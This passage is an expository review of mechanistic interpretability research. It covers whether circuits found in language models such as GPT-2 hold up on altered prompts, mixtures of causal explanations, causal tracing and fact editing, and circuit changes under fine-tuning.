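Huang and colleagues also compared each alignment's interchange intervention accuracy with how well it predicted mistakes. The two generally rose together, but some variables in early layers predicted mistakes poorly despite almost perfect intervention scores. The researchers suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. The intervention score therefore can't replace a test on altered inputs.

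### Known circuits and new prompts

Some changes to a prompt hardly affect the mechanism. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), researchers replaced the places and objects in sentences such as one where John gives a bag to Mary. The model's preference for the right name fell only from 3.73 to 3.47, and the most important attention heads had almost the same effect as before. The effects of individual features varied more, and some were weaker with the new words.

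Changing the structure of the sentence is a harder test. The usual explanation of how GPT-2 small does this task is that it finds all the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added short sentences such as "Mary was happy" so that both names occurred at least twice. Discarding repeated names then leaves no name to output. The table shows how often the full model and the isolated circuit would choose Mary if John and Mary were the only options. These figures are converted from the paper's average scores.

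| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit's preference divided by the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary occurs once, John twice | 97% | 96% | 0.90 |
| Both occur twice | 89% | 94% | 1.29 |
| Mary occurs three times, John twice | 77% | 96% | 2.59 |

The model still usually gets the right answer, so the three steps can't be the full explanation. More surprisingly, the circuit does better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to researchers' method of testing a circuit by disabling every path outside it. On the altered prompts, the heads that detect repeated names can then receive information only from John's second occurrence, so they always mark John as repeated and the circuit outputs Mary. In the full model, these heads also receive information about Mary's repetition, which makes the answer less certain.

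When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the same components. The new circuits shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the original, and the differences were extra connections from the added words. Most of the heads also kept the roles that earlier research had given them, even though the three-step account of how the components work together failed on these prompts.

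*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares circuits found on different versions of the same task, which vary in sentence structure, complexity or subject. The tests covered four tasks and three language models. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in the remaining 7 neither did.

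An explanation tested on only one kind of input can fail badly on others. In one task, the model reads which object is in each of several boxes and has to say what is in one of them. Researchers found a circuit using questions about the first box. It reproduced 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

A circuit with a high score can also contain two mechanisms instead of one. The same study searched for a single circuit using a mix of addition problems and questions about boxes. The circuit it found recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on boxes, at least as much as a separate circuit for each task. It worked on both tasks because it contained a mechanism for each. The separate circuits were nearly useless on each other's tasks, and almost every connection in the combined circuit came from one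 or both of them.

Comparing circuits requires a baseline, because even two searches on the same task rarely give identical circuits. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) concerns language models that rate text. In one test, 74.9% of the connections stayed the same after the instruction was reworded. Circuits from two halves of the original data shared only 65% to 70%, so the quarter that differed after rewording is not evidence that the mechanism changed.

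The same components can also pass on different information. Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), along with the signals that make each attention head look at a particular word. In GPT-2, the circuits grouped by the order of the names, while in Pythia they depended more on details of the wording. When given the task in several languages, a model reused many components but often sent different signals between them. An explanation of what a component's activations represent may therefore fail in another language even if the component still matters there.

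### Different explanations for different inputs

If an algorithm correctly predicts the results of 70% of interchange interventions, it may be right about most inputs or slightly wrong about all of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, deal with this by using different high-level models for different inputs.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could find separate variables for the three numbers in the first few layers, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, no informative high-level model was right for every input. GPT-2 seemed to have already added two of the numbers on some inputs but not on others.

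A high-level model with a single variable for the total, copied to the output, always passes. It is uninformative, though, because it doesn't describe any of the steps. Pîslar and colleagues use it only for inputs that no other candidate can explain. For each of the other candidates, they look for a large group of inputs on which it reaches a chosen interchange intervention accuracy. They assign the largest group to its candidate, then repeat the search with the remaining inputs. They call the share of inputs with an informative model the strength of the explanation.

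Their second task was to evaluate logical expressions, such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When they required perfect accuracy, single models explained half of the inputs or fewer, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. When they required 80% accuracy, both single models and combinations explained every input.

This is more informative than a single average because it shows where each explanation works. But the search groups inputs by their test results, so it gives no rule for deciding which group a new input belongs to. We would need such a rule to use the combined model on new inputs. The alignment map that failed on new names had the same weakness. A condition such as "neither difference is more than 199 times the other" is better because anyone can check it in advance.

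*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* offers a partial solution by grouping prompts according to how much each connection seems to contribute to the model's answer, then finding a circuit for each group. One could assign a new prompt to a group by calculating the same quantities for it. The paper treats the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which researchers still have to test.

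### Finding a fact and editing it

An explanation may also stop working when the weights change. In the hand-built network, the last two weights into the output are −0.99. If we change both to −*c*, with 0 ≤ *c* < 1, the circuit's prediction holds unless one difference is more than (1 + *c*)/(1 − *c*) times the other.

| Last two weights | Answers when objects are 0 or 1 | Largest ratio of differences before the circuit fails |
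|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | All correct | 3 |
| −0.9 | All correct | 19 |
| −0.99 | All correct | 199 |
| −0.999 | All correct | 1,999 |
| −1 | Always yes | None |

Changing the weights from −0.99 to −0.5 leaves every answer on 0s and 1s unchanged but greatly reduces the range over which the explanation holds. The explanation fails if the weights instead move from −0.99 to −1, a change of only 0.01.

Research on changing language models' weights has focused mostly on editing facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. A natural plan is to find where the model stores the fact and make the edit there. Causal tracing is one way to look for that place. Researchers add noise to the words "the Eiffel Tower" until the model can no longer name the city, then restore the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring them somewhere brings back the answer, the fact seems to be stored there.

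*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this plan and found little support for it. The study compared several ways to edit weights, including fine-tuning and the specialised methods ROME and MEMIT. After accounting for which layer was edited, the tracing result explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well the edit worked. Editing five layers instead of one, to match how the tracing experiments restored activations, made little difference.

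Later work also weakened the inference in the other direction, from a successful edit at one location to the conclusion that the model's behaviour originates there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) developed a way to find the best possible edit at any chosen location, so that a poorly chosen edit wouldn't count against a location. In one of their examples, the best edits at random locations worked as well as training the whole model. A successful edit is then little or no evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made.

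In October 2026 it was still unclear when editing specific locations in a model works better than training it. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes an attempt to locate the causes of AI agents' failures using records of human supervisors correcting them. The researchers compared editing those locations with training the agents to imitate the corrections. They wrote down their predictions before running the experiments on five families of models, and two proposed rules about when editing would do better were false. Localized editing had one stable success, which they replicated. But in some cases the result depended on the random seed, and the researchers could not predict which method would work better from any of the quick measurements they tried.

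Tracing gives evidence about what happens when someone changes activations and leaves the weights alone. An editor needs to know what happens when the weights change, so these failures don't show that tracing gives false results. In the hand-built network, knowing that the first layer compares the objects in each pair would not reveal the easiest way to make the network answer yes to everything, which is to change the last two weights to −1.

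### Further training

Fine-tuning usually changes many weights at once, and whether a mechanism survives seems to depend on what the model could already do. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on sentences like the one about John and Mary, which the model could already complete, strengthened the existing mechanism without adding a new one, even when training went on for longer. The training also strengthened heads that make the correct name less likely.

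However, after three passes through the training data, one more head had begun to copy the right name to the output, as several others already did. A description of the mechanism's roles would still have been accurate, but a list of the heads in each role would have been out of date. An engineer using the old list to disable the mechanism might have missed the new head.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) argues that such tasks give a one-sided picture, because fine-tuning is most useful for tasks a model does badly. It used five mathematical tasks on which the models initially had low accuracy. Fine-tuning produced new circuits and changed the connections between components more than the components themselves. The changes became smaller as training went on.

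The two studies are compatible, because further training on a familiar task can strengthen the mechanism that already performs it, while learning a new task requires new connections. Neither result justifies much confidence about a large model that developers retrain on many tasks at once. Another reason for caution is that, in 2026 measurements by He and colleagues, the circuit in one GPT-2 model grew and shrank again late in ordinary training.

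*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found similar circuits, such as those that continue repeated text, in models of different kinds and sizes. The paper suggests that these circuits therefore carry out stable functions. This is a reason to look for such a circuit again after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the same attention heads will form it. A more direct test would be to fit an alignment before fine-tuning and check, without refitting, whether it still predicts the effects of interventions afterwards.

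Geiger, Harding and Icard think an explanation of how a system will behave after further learning will generally have to take the learning method into account. The hand-built network shows why. Suppose an engineer wants to correct its mistake on the input with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.001. She trains only the weights into the output and uses the output itself as the loss, since it should be zero. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 corrects the mistake, but it moves two of the weights from 1 and −0.99 to about 0.99 and −1, and the network now wrongly answers yes on (1, 0, 0, 0). The first layer still records that the first pair differs, but the three-gate circuit no longer predicts the answer, even when every object is 0 or 1. With a step size of 0.0045, the same training would have corrected the mistake and kept the answers right on all sixteen inputs made up of 0s and 1s. Nobody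 could have predicted which would happen from the original network alone, because the step size is part of the training.
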